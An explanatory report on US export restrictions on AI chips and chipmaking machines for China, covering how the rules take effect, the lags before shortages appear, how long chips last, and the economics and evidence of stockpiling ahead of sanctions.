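# Time lags and stockpiling in the effectiveness of chip export restrictions

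## What the chip restrictions cover and how a rule takes effect

Chip export restrictions require companies to get government permission before selling advanced semiconductors, or the machines that make them, to buyers in certain countries. The United States has applied such rules to Chinese buyers since 2019, and Japan and the Netherlands have brought in similar limits. American officials say they want to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance, and they single out artificial intelligence (AI) as a technology that serves both.

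Chip export restrictions rarely work at once. Officials take time to decide on them, buyers who expect them can order early, and hardware already delivered keeps working for years. Measuring any of these delays requires knowing what the rules cover and the day they take effect.

### AI chips, memory and chipmaking machines

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the leading ones, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. The main Chinese alternative is the Ascend series from Huawei, a telecoms and electronics group.

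Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it using a huge body of text or images. One chip would take far too long, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. Running the finished model also takes chips, and more of them as more people use it. Developers can therefore partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts this among the oversights of the first broad rule, from October 2022, because a developer could still train large models, though inefficiently, by linking many weaker chips.

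The rules classify a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, which was the threshold in 2022. The threshold applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower links that it could still sell in China. In October 2023 US officials dropped the link-speed test, lowered the minimum TPP to 1,600, and added a test of performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area) to catch small but efficient designs.

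A fast processor sits idle if data reach it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases this bottleneck. Its memory layers are stacked, joined by thousands of vertical connections, and placed next to the processor in the same package. According to CSIS, HBM transfers data more than 130 times as fast as conventional memory, at 3.35 terabytes per second compared with 25 gigabytes per second. In 2023 the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung held 53 and 38 per cent of the HBM market, and the American firm Micron held 9 per cent. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, covering the HBM2E generation and later ones. Chinese makers had not yet mastered HBM2E, and Huawei's best AI processors still depended on supplies of it from Samsung.

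Chipmaking machines include lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and tools that deposit thin layers of material, etch parts of them away and inspect the result. ASML of the Netherlands leads in lithography. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States make deposition and etching tools, while KLA, also American, specialises in inspection.

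Unlike an imported chip, an imported chipmaking machine keeps producing for as long as it runs, and buyers sometimes get more out of it than the rule-writers expected. The October 2022 rule aimed to hold Chinese production of processors at the 14/16-nanometre level. In September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker. SMIC had no access to the newest lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, so it used older deep-ultraviolet machines and split each fine pattern into several coarser exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. By then, after American diplomacy in March 2023, the Netherlands had agreed to restrict the most advanced deep-ultraviolet machines. The December 2024 rule went further and covered some tools that factories use for both older and advanced chips.

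### Licences, lists and letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the US export rules, decides on licences, and enforces both the rules and the licence terms. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the rules are in the Export Administration Regulations.

Its basic instrument is the licence requirement, which bars anyone from exporting a given item to a given place, user or use without government permission. Whether this amounts to a ban depends largely on the review policy, which tells applicants how BIS will treat their requests. Under a "presumption of denial", applicants should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case" review, BIS and other departments weigh each application.

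In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Exporters still need a licence. The new policy applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it ships to customers in the United States, and an American laboratory must test samples before export. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more licence applications a year.

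Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cite estimates that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s and that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, the chip Nvidia had tailored to the earlier limits for China. A licensed sale also needs China's approval to import the chips. According to Tang and Tran, Beijing was reportedly approving imports selectively and in some cases made approval conditional on purchases of Chinese chips.

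The licence requirement for AI chips depends on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are based, as well as on the destination. In guidance of May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that they need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)). This includes a Chinese firm's subsidiary in a third country.

The Entity List names organisations that nobody may sell controlled US goods to without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can extend that requirement to goods that would not otherwise need a licence. In December 2024 it added some 140 companies to the list. Chinese corporate groups are often opaque, so an unlisted affiliate can buy what a listed one cannot. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with a rule that extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed firms. Six weeks later it suspended the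 rule for a year, from 10 November 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

Most of the hardware is made in factories outside the United States, where American export law would not normally apply. Under the foreign direct product rule, however, BIS claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, software or tools. The rule has several versions, each for a particular combination of goods, destinations, users or uses. BIS used both the Entity List and this rule against Huawei early on, listing the company in 2019 and widening the rule against it in 2020.

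Until December 2024, the restrictions only partly covered chipmaking machines. A supplier could not ship a restricted machine from the United States to an advanced Chinese factory, but it could ship the same machine from a plant abroad if no Americans helped make, sell, install or service it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) closed that route for many machines. It also covers foreign machines simply because they contain a chip that could not have been made without American technology.

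BIS can also act faster by sending a company an "is-informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a particular product, customer or use. The requirement binds the recipient at once, without publication. BIS used such a letter for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and another to extend export controls to advanced AI models in June 2026.

Rules issued quickly can be less clear. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, criticised the June letter for not identifying the controlled items for which the models were supposedly required. The letter also treated remote use of a model through a programming interface as a controlled release. Companies had long relied on three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that supported the opposite view and were still on the BIS website.

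### How a draft becomes a binding rule

The November 2026 rule on remote access shows how a rule ordinarily takes effect. It concerns data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the earlier position to January 2009, when BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. A Chinese company could therefore use chips abroad that it could not import.

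The first step is drafting the rule, which BIS normally does itself. It may consult its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, as it did before the October 2022 rule. The text of the November 2026 rule, however, was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

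If a rule counts as significant, the draft then goes for review to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, where other departments can comment on it. Outsiders can see that a draft has arrived but cannot read it. On 26 February 2026, the office announced that it had received a BIS rule named "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026). BIS intended the rule to replace parts of an earlier one on the worldwide sale of AI chips.

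BIS then files the rule for public inspection, which lets anyone read the full text before it appears in the Federal Register. BIS announced the remote-access rule on 15 November 2026. It filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Federal Register published the rule on 19 November, and it took effect the same day.

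From that date an exporter needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals about 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January 2026 policy. Data centres that share work across a network count together. The rule also began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers.

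Companies do not always have to comply with a rule as soon as it takes effect. Data centres that were already providing such services to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A savings clause gives qualifying shipments already under way 30 days to finish their journey. In other rules, BIS sets a separate compliance date. The December 2024 rule, for example, took effect on 2 December, but exporters did not have to follow its memory and machine controls until 31 December.

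Comments come last. The public has until 19 January 2027 to respond to the remote-access rule, two months after it began to bind.

Ordinary American rulemaking follows a different order. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally publishes a proposal, collects comments, and then issues a final rule that takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from all of these requirements. BIS can therefore issue an "interim final rule", which has full legal force from its effective date and includes a request for comments that may lead to later changes. It can also skip comments altogether, as it did when it issued the H200 policy as a final rule.

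The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), as an interim final rule, and companies complained about the procedure. BIS replied a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which addressed 43 comments on 78 topics. Some commenters wanted BIS to consult industry before issuing such a broad rule, and one said BIS had not seemed ready to explain it. BIS agreed that consultation prevents mistakes and that more lead time helps companies comply, but said that national security had required speed and that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

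"Interim" can last a long time. When BIS issued the December 2024 rule it was still reviewing comments on the rules of October 2023.

### The main rules and their dates

The table covers rules published in the Federal Register since October 2022, when BIS first restricted whole classes of AI chips for China, so it omits the H20 letter of April 2025. The H200 decision became public earlier than the date in its row, because President Trump announced it in December 2025, before BIS wrote the policy into its regulations.

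The January 2025 entry is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and a control on the weights, or learned numbers, of some AI models. Companies would have had to start complying on 15 May 2025, according to a notice on the legal news site JD Supra (2025). BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, but it formally removed most of the provisions only in November 2026.

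| Rule | Announced | Published | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines for China | 7 October 2022 | 13 October 2022 | First parts on 7 October 2022 |
| Lower chip thresholds, more machines, more countries | Mid-October 2023 | 25 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 for most provisions |
| High-bandwidth memory, more machines, wider foreign direct product rules | 2 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 2 December 2024; compliance with memory and machine controls from 31 December 2024 |
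| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | 15 January 2025 | 13 January 2025; compliance due from 15 May 2025, but BIS did not enforce it |
| Case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips | 13 January 2026 | 15 January 2026 | 15 January 2026 |
| Remote access through data centres abroad | 15 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 19 November 2026; existing services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence |

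## The separate delays between a decision and a shortage

When a rule takes effect, officials have often known for months about the gap in the controls that it addresses, and buyers may not run short of hardware until months later. Five delays separate the discovery of a gap from a weaker Chinese product.

### The five delays

The decision lag is the time from when officials recognise a gap in the controls to when they issue a rule. It includes drafting, consultation with other departments and any White House review. Outsiders rarely know when it began, but they can sometimes work out its maximum length. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 chips to comply with the October 2022 rule, so officials can hardly have recognised that gap much before then. They announced a fix in mid-October 2023, which makes the decision lag about a year at most.

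The notice window is the time from when buyers can foresee a restriction to when it applies to them. It may open long before the rule is published, because buyers can learn of it from leaks, speeches or the White House budget office's announcement that it has received a draft. Buyers who fear losing their supply can use this time to order ahead.

The next delay comes from existing orders, some of which still arrive after a rule takes effect, for example under the 30-day savings clause in the remote-access rule.

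Buyers then install the chips they have stockpiled. The coverage time is how long those chips can meet demand after new supply stops.

The last delay is between a hardware shortage and weaker products. Developers need months to install chips, train a model on them and release it. Alderson (2025), in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, put the lag at roughly 12 months, so the models available at the end of 2025 reflected the data centres built by 2024.

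These delays mostly follow one another, so their lengths add up. But the notice window can overlap with the decision lag if buyers learn of a rule while officials are still drafting it. The overlap counts only once in the total, but it gives buyers time to build a larger stockpile, which takes longer to run down.

The A800 and H800 case gives a rough idea of the total delay. The decision lag was up to 12 months, and about one more month passed between the announcement and 17 November 2023, when most of the rule took effect. The other three delays are assumptions: one month for the last deliveries, about 8.5 months for buyers to use up a year's worth of stored purchases at recent growth rates, and 12 months for products to show the effect. The total is 34.5 months, or nearly three years, and more than half of it is assumed.

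A government controls only some of these delays. It can draft rules faster, keep its plans quiet, shorten the savings clause or send an "is-informed" letter. But it cannot take back chips that buyers already own, and it has little influence over how quickly buyers use them or how long their developers take to train a model.

The total delay matters because some arguments for the restrictions depend on them working soon. According to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a summary from the International Center for Law & Economics, the controls could give the United States an advantage if transformative AI arrives within two or three years. If it takes a decade or more, China may learn to make its own chips first. In the example above, almost two years pass between the announcement and the effect on products, which takes up most of that two-to-three-year window.

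### How a ban affects the installed base

The installed base is all the restricted hardware that a country or firm already owns and can use. Counting chips measures it poorly, because a new chip can do the work of several old ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore uses "H100-equivalents", dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip released in 2022.

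A simple equation describes how the base changes from one year to the next:

next year's installed base = (1 − loss rate) × this year's base + new purchases

The loss rate is the share of a country's computing power that breaks or goes out of use during the year. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power, loses 1 per cent of them a year and buys 151 new units in the first year. It will have 250 units at the end of that year, or 99 if an export ban stops all its purchases. The ban stops the growth but leaves almost all of the existing computing power in place. After four years without purchases, the country would still have 96 units.

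The result depends heavily on the loss rate. A chip counts as lost when it fails or when its owner decides it is no longer worth running.

### How long AI chips last

The best public data on failures come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) analysed its error logs and repairs in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) Over 895 days, the operators replaced four of Delta's 448 A100s (the generation before the H100), a rate of 0.4 per cent a year. Over 146 days, they replaced two of its 608 H100s, a rate of 0.8 per cent a year.

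Memory was the weak point of the H100s. A chip can replace a failed part of its memory with a spare row, but it has a limited number of these. Both H100s that the operators replaced had memory errors that spare rows could not repair. The four A100s had failed to start up.

Six replacements are a small sample, and Delta's chips were used less heavily than many. Average utilisation was 51 per cent for the A100s and 41 per cent for the H100s, and a company training large models would aim for much higher rates. Errors also waste computing time without destroying any hardware. Cui and colleagues calculated that an operator would need 5 per cent more capacity to keep large jobs running 99.9 per cent of the time.

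Some reports give a much higher failure rate. An AFP article in SpaceDaily cited an annual rate of 9 per cent from a study by Meta. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traced this figure to a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s, in which faulty chips and memory caused 220 unplanned stoppages. Meta was counting interruptions rather than permanent failures, and a restart fixes most memory errors. Even if 9 per cent of chips did fail each year, about three-quarters of a stock that received no new chips would still work after three years.

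Large cloud companies also keep chips for a long time. Google retired its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. According to Zeoli, neither company did so because the chips had stopped working. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, according to the technology blogger Sean Goedecke. Cloud companies benefit from saying that their hardware lasts, but their customers can still rent the old chips.

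A chip's useful life is more disputed. The investor Michael Burry considers two or three years realistic, while Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six. Burry accuses technology companies of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, which he estimates will understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025).

The argument that chips have a short useful life is based on electricity. A data centre has a limited power supply, and each new generation of chips does more work per watt. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that an owner will eventually earn far more by using that power for newer chips. An old chip becomes worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for.

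Rental prices in 2026 support a longer estimate of a chip's useful life. Renting an A100 cost $4.10 an hour when Amazon introduced it in 2020 and $1.02 to $1.58 six years later, according to Zeoli, who puts the running cost at about $0.40. If the rent keeps falling at the same 18 per cent a year, it will reach the running cost in roughly another five to seven years. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

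An export ban probably lengthens the economic life of chips. Owners usually retire a working chip to replace it with a better one, which a buyer under a ban may not be able to get. Cheap AI services from abroad could still make an old chip unprofitable, though a government that wants its own computing power might keep it running anyway. A loss rate of about 1 per cent a year is therefore a reasonable starting point for AI chips in the first years of a ban. Chipmaking machines wear differently because they need regular parts and servicing.

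### How fast a frozen stock falls behind

A country that keeps all its chips can still fall behind quickly, because its rivals keep buying. The research group Epoch AI estimates chip sales from financial reports and company disclosures. Its *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, October 2026) estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

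If a country's chip stock stays the same while a rival's grows 2.5-fold a year, the ratio of its stock to the rival's falls to 40 per cent of its starting value after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6.4 per cent after three. Chip failures make little difference. The three-year figure is 6.2 per cent if the country loses 1 per cent of its chips each year, and 4.8 per cent if it loses 9 per cent.

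The October estimate measures growth in sales, but this calculation uses the growth rate of the whole stock. The two rates converge if sales grow at a steady rate and few chips fail, because recent purchases then make up most of the stock. At 2.5-fold growth a year, 60 per cent of all installed computing power is less than a year old. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also estimates directly that the stock grew 2.6-fold in a year.

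Other estimates cover different periods and chips. Epoch AI earlier estimated that Nvidia's total installed computing power had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and that of all major chip designers 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The highest figure is for the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that this capacity had grown much faster than raw computing power. The table shows what each rate would mean for a frozen stock.

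| Annual growth of the rival's stock | What the rate describes | Ratio after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | Nvidia chips since 2019 | 43% | 19% | 8.2% |
| 2.5-fold | Quarterly sales of AI chips since 2024 | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 2.6-fold | All AI computing power, latest year | 38% | 15% | 5.7% |
| 3.3-fold | All major designers since 2022 | 30% | 9.2% | 2.8% |
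| 4.6-fold | Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 22% | 4.7% | 1.0% |

These percentages are relative to the starting ratio, which was already low for China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. China therefore has about 14 per cent as much as the United States. If China got no more chips from any source while the American stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have less than 6 per cent as much after one year and less than 1 per cent after three.

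### How long a stockpile lasts

A stockpile postpones this decline. The simplest estimate of how long it lasts divides the number of stored chips by the number the buyer normally installs each year. This estimate is too long when demand is growing, because the buyer needs more chips each month than the month before.

Suppose a buyer is purchasing chips at a rate of P a year when supply stops. It has stored S years' worth at that rate, or S × P chips, and its demand for new chips grows by a factor g each year. After t years it needs chips at a rate of P × g^t. Adding up this demand from the start of the ban to time T gives P × (g^T − 1) / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. The stockpile runs out when this total equals S × P, which happens at:

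T = ln(1 + S × ln g) / ln g

For g = 2.5, ln g is about 0.916, so a stockpile of one year's purchases lasts ln(1.916) / 0.916 = 0.71 years, or about 8.5 months. Two years' purchases last about 13.6 months, so doubling the stockpile adds only about five months. The table shows how many months other stockpiles last at different growth rates.

| Stockpile, in years of purchases at the current rate | No growth in demand | 1.5-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 3.3-fold a year |
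|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 24.0 | 17.6 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 36.0 | 23.6 | 17.3 | 15.3 |

The "current rate" is the rate on the day supply stops. A buyer in a fast-growing market was purchasing far less a year earlier, so a stockpile equal to its last twelve months of purchases will last less than a year. At 2.5-fold annual growth, it will last about six months.

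Global sales are an imperfect measure of Chinese demand because they are limited by what factories can supply, and demand may be growing faster. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, which would shorten the time a stockpile lasts. A buyer can make its stockpile last longer by installing chips more slowly, but it then starts to fall behind sooner.

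### Absolute and relative shortages

A shortage can be absolute, meaning that a buyer has less computing power than before, or relative, meaning that it has less than a rival even if its own total is rising.

Under the stock equation, a country with a yearly loss rate of 1 per cent avoids an absolute shortage if its yearly purchases equal 1 per cent of its installed base. To keep up with a rival whose capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it must buy 151 per cent of its base. If its purchases fall between those two levels, its capacity grows but it falls behind the rival.

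If a country can still buy chips equal to half its existing base each year, its computing power grows 1.49-fold a year and more than triples in three years. But the ratio of its computing power to its rival's falls to 60 per cent of its starting value after one year, 36 per cent after two and 21 per cent after three. News that Chinese computing capacity is growing is therefore weak evidence that the restrictions have failed. It would be better to compare that growth with how fast capacity would have grown without the restrictions, but nobody can observe this directly.

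After a complete ban, the buyer can keep growing as planned until its stockpile runs out, perhaps 8.5 months after supply stops. Both a relative and an absolute shortage begin then, but at a loss rate of 1 per cent a year the absolute shortage would be barely noticeable for years.

A country with fewer chips than its rival may still have enough to build a particular AI system. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. The largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, so China could match them by concentrating a small part of its stock in one place. CSIS expected this to become much harder by 2030, when training a single leading model could take millions of chips. A stock that stopped growing might therefore be enough for several years and then quite suddenly fall short.

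### What the calculations leave out

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. ICLE notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive reasoning model, R1, that reportedly needed far less computing power than American companies typically use. Such advances can offset an absolute shortage of chips, but they do less to close a relative one if rivals can adopt the same methods and run them on more hardware.

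A ban on finished chips does not stop domestic production from adding to China's installed base, although limits on memory and chipmaking machines may slow it. Huawei's Ascend chips accounted for 1.9 million of China's 4.6 million chips in the CSIS projection. They are weaker than the leading American chips, so their share of computing power would be smaller than their share of the chip count.

Smuggling also adds chips that don't appear in official sales figures. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024, but considers smuggling unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with large American companies. Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad, which gives them more to use without increasing the number of chips in China.

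Finally, the calculations assume that a ban stays in place, but governments can loosen restrictions, as the US did for Chinese buyers with its H200 policy of January 2026. A buyer that expects such a change may ration its stockpile until supply resumes.

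## Why buyers stock up before a ban, and how to recognise it

A stockpile postpones a shortage, but it costs money and the buyer may never need it. Buyers therefore have to judge how likely a ban is and how much it would hurt them. Outsiders see only the purchases and have to infer the reason.

### The buyer's calculation

A buyer who stocks up pays for a chip before needing it, which costs interest or ties up cash. Storage and insurance add a little to the cost. The chip also loses value while it sits in the warehouse.

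A ban, on the other hand, costs the buyer the profit that each missing chip would have earned, minus whatever the best legal substitute can earn. Buying ahead makes sense when the expected loss is greater than the cost of holding the chip:

p × L > h × m

Here p is the chance that a ban will block the purchase, L is the loss for each missing chip, h is the monthly cost of holding a chip, and m is the number of months until the buyer needs it.

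Suppose a chip costs $20,000. Each year, interest comes to 8 per cent of the price, storage and insurance come to 2 per cent, and the chip loses 18 per cent of its value, the rate at which A100 rents have fallen. Holding it then costs $5,600 a year, or about $467 a month. If the buyer would lose $15,000 for each chip it could not get, and puts the chance of a ban at 40 per cent, the expected loss is $6,000 per chip. That equals the cost of holding a chip for almost 13 months, so the buyer should order everything it will need over that period.

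| Chance of a ban | Expected loss per chip | Months of future needs worth buying now |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,500 | 3.2 |
| 20% | $3,000 | 6.4 |
| 40% | $6,000 | 12.9 |
| 80% | $12,000 | 25.7 |

Even an unlikely ban justifies some stockpiling, and a hint from an official can justify much more. The example assumes a lasting ban that starts immediately. A buyer who expects a short ban, or a good chance of a licence, has less to lose and should stockpile less.

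Real buyers may also lack the cash to stockpile, or find that the factories have no spare capacity. Some spend their money on replacing the threatened supplier instead. Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory-chip maker, had more than 800 staff working full-time for two years to remove American products from its supply chain, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*.

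### Why sellers and governments may encourage it

A seller that expects a ban has good reason to deliver early, because filling orders afterwards may be illegal. It may also have parts made for one customer that it cannot easily sell to others. Early delivery is less attractive if other customers want the same factory capacity, or if the seller fears that officials will punish it for rushing.

Sellers also look for business that the rules still allow. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx kept selling it many types of advanced chips. They made these chips outside the United States, and CSIS explains that the rules at the time did not cover them.

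A government has more reasons to stockpile than a firm does, because it also counts losses that no single company bears, such as a delayed weapons programme or a stoppage that spreads from one industry to others. It can subsidise purchases, keep a national reserve, or pool the orders of many firms to get better terms. In the example above, an interest-free state loan would cut the cost of holding a chip from $5,600 to $4,000 a year. If the government also valued the loss at $30,000 rather than $15,000, a 40 per cent chance of a ban would justify buying three years' needs in advance.

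But a government that wants its own chip industry may not want firms to stockpile foreign chips. China has spent more than $100 billion on becoming self-sufficient in semiconductors, according to CSIS, and its reported conditions on H200 imports also favour Chinese chips.

### Four tests for stockpiling

Ordinary buying can look like stockpiling. In a growing market, firms buy more chips every month and use them immediately. Most manufacturers also keep a safety stock, a routine reserve against late deliveries, which grows with their sales whatever governments do.

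Smuggling differs from stockpiling because it happens after the ban, but a finished product rarely shows when its maker bought the parts. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, for example, contained memory chips from SK Hynix. SK Hynix said it had stopped dealing with Huawei after the American restrictions, and began investigating how Huawei had got the chips. They could have come from an old stockpile or a later purchase through a middleman.

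Four tests help to identify stockpiling.

A buyer that is stocking up buys more than its past growth would predict. AI chip sales are growing so fast, however, that almost any buyer would appear to be stocking up if compared with last year's average. Comparing the buyer with similar firms that face no ban is more reliable. Even a clear excess doesn't prove stockpiling, because the firm may have used the extra chips immediately.

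Stockpiling should peak shortly before buyers expect to lose their supply, and only in the products they expect to lose. If imports of a threatened chip jump while imports of a similar, unthreatened chip do not, a general boom is probably not the cause, though a product launch could be. Buyers may also respond to a rumour rather than an official date. But an analyst who searches for a rumour after seeing a jump in imports will usually find one, so finding one is weak evidence of stockpiling.

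One sign of stockpiling is a fall in purchases afterwards. Suppose a firm that normally buys 100 chips a month buys 160 a month for three months and then 40 a month for the next three. It has bought 180 chips early without buying any more in total. But a ban also makes purchases fall, so a drop after a ban is weak evidence of earlier stockpiling. This test works best when officials postpone or cancel a ban that buyers had expected.

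Rising inventories in company accounts are the most direct evidence of stockpiling, because inventories are goods that a firm has bought or made but not yet sold. But accounts report inventories in money rather than in chips, so a price rise looks like a larger stock. Inventories also rise when customers do not want a firm's products. A cloud company that buys AI chips for its own data centres normally records them as equipment, even before installing them. Chips held by a distributor do not appear in the final buyer's accounts.

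The evidence of stockpiling is strong when a buyer's purchases of the threatened product, but not of other products, jump just before the ban is expected and its inventories rise by a similar amount. Such detailed data are rare, and most research relies on country-level trade data.

### Research on threatened sanctions

If buyers stock up, a threat of sanctions should increase trade. *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade* (Afesorgbor, 2019) tested this with data from 1960 to 2009 and a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. Threats increased trade between the country making them and its target, while imposed sanctions reduced it. The difference also appeared in trade in food and medicines. Afesorgbor suggested stockpiling as a possible explanation, but trade figures don't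 record whether the goods were stored.

*Winning the War* (Allen, 2019), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Kentucky, covers 180 countries from 1950 to 2005 and excludes sanctions over trade disputes. When an exporting country threatened sanctions, its sales to the target rose by 43 per cent. The targets also bought 42 per cent more from their main suppliers in other countries. Threats by importing countries had no significant effect, even though firms in those countries could also have stocked up.

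Allen also found that sanctions imposed by the exporting country had no significant effect on its sales to the target. This fits the stockpiling explanation less well, because buyers who had stocked up should have bought less. The size of the estimates also depends on how the analysis treats pairs of countries that do not trade. Allen replaced zero trade with one dollar before taking logarithms, so pairs that started or stopped trading had a large influence on the averages.

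Later studies found that trade fell before sanctions began. *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade* (Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2021) found this in a newer and larger database of sanctions. The most detailed evidence comes from *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025), which used Russian customs records to compare monthly imports of the same narrowly defined product from different countries.

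Nine governments and blocs sanctioned exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They imposed most of the sanctions in the first two months, and importers do not seem to have expected those. Egorov and colleagues therefore concentrated on the later ones, which importers could often predict because another government had already sanctioned the same product. After allowing for general changes in each product and each supplying country, imports of the affected goods were already 34 per cent below their pre-war level before these later sanctions took effect, and 47 per cent below it afterwards.

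The researchers found no sign that Russian buyers had stocked up directly from the sanctioning countries. They suggest that exporters were gradually winding down business they expected to lose. However, imports of the same products from countries friendly to Russia, such as China and Turkey, rose months before the first sanctions on those products. Russian buyers may therefore have prepared in ways that do not appear in data on trade with the sanctioning countries.

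Newer statistical methods also cast some doubt on the size of the older estimates. Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From Imposition to Lifting*, found that complete trade sanctions cut trade between the two sides by 58 per cent, an effect about 50 per cent larger than the traditional method gives. They list Afesorgbor's study among the earlier work that used the traditional method. But they measured the effects of sanctions while in force and after removal, so their results do not directly contradict the finding about threats. Their method assumes that trade does not change before a sanction begins. If buyers stock up, trade before the sanction is unusually high and the later fall looks larger than it should.

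### Whether these results apply to chips

A country's trade totals can hide a rush to buy chips. If the chips facing a ban make up 2 per cent of a country's imports from the sanctioning country and buyers triple their orders, total imports rise by only 4 per cent. Annual data can also hide a rush if the rise in imports before the ban and the fall after it happen in the same year and partly cancel out.

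Chips are in some ways easier to stockpile than most goods. They are small and valuable, so storage costs little compared with the price, and buyers can sometimes work out exactly what to order from the technical limits in a draft rule. But chips lose value quickly, and only a few factories can make the best ones.

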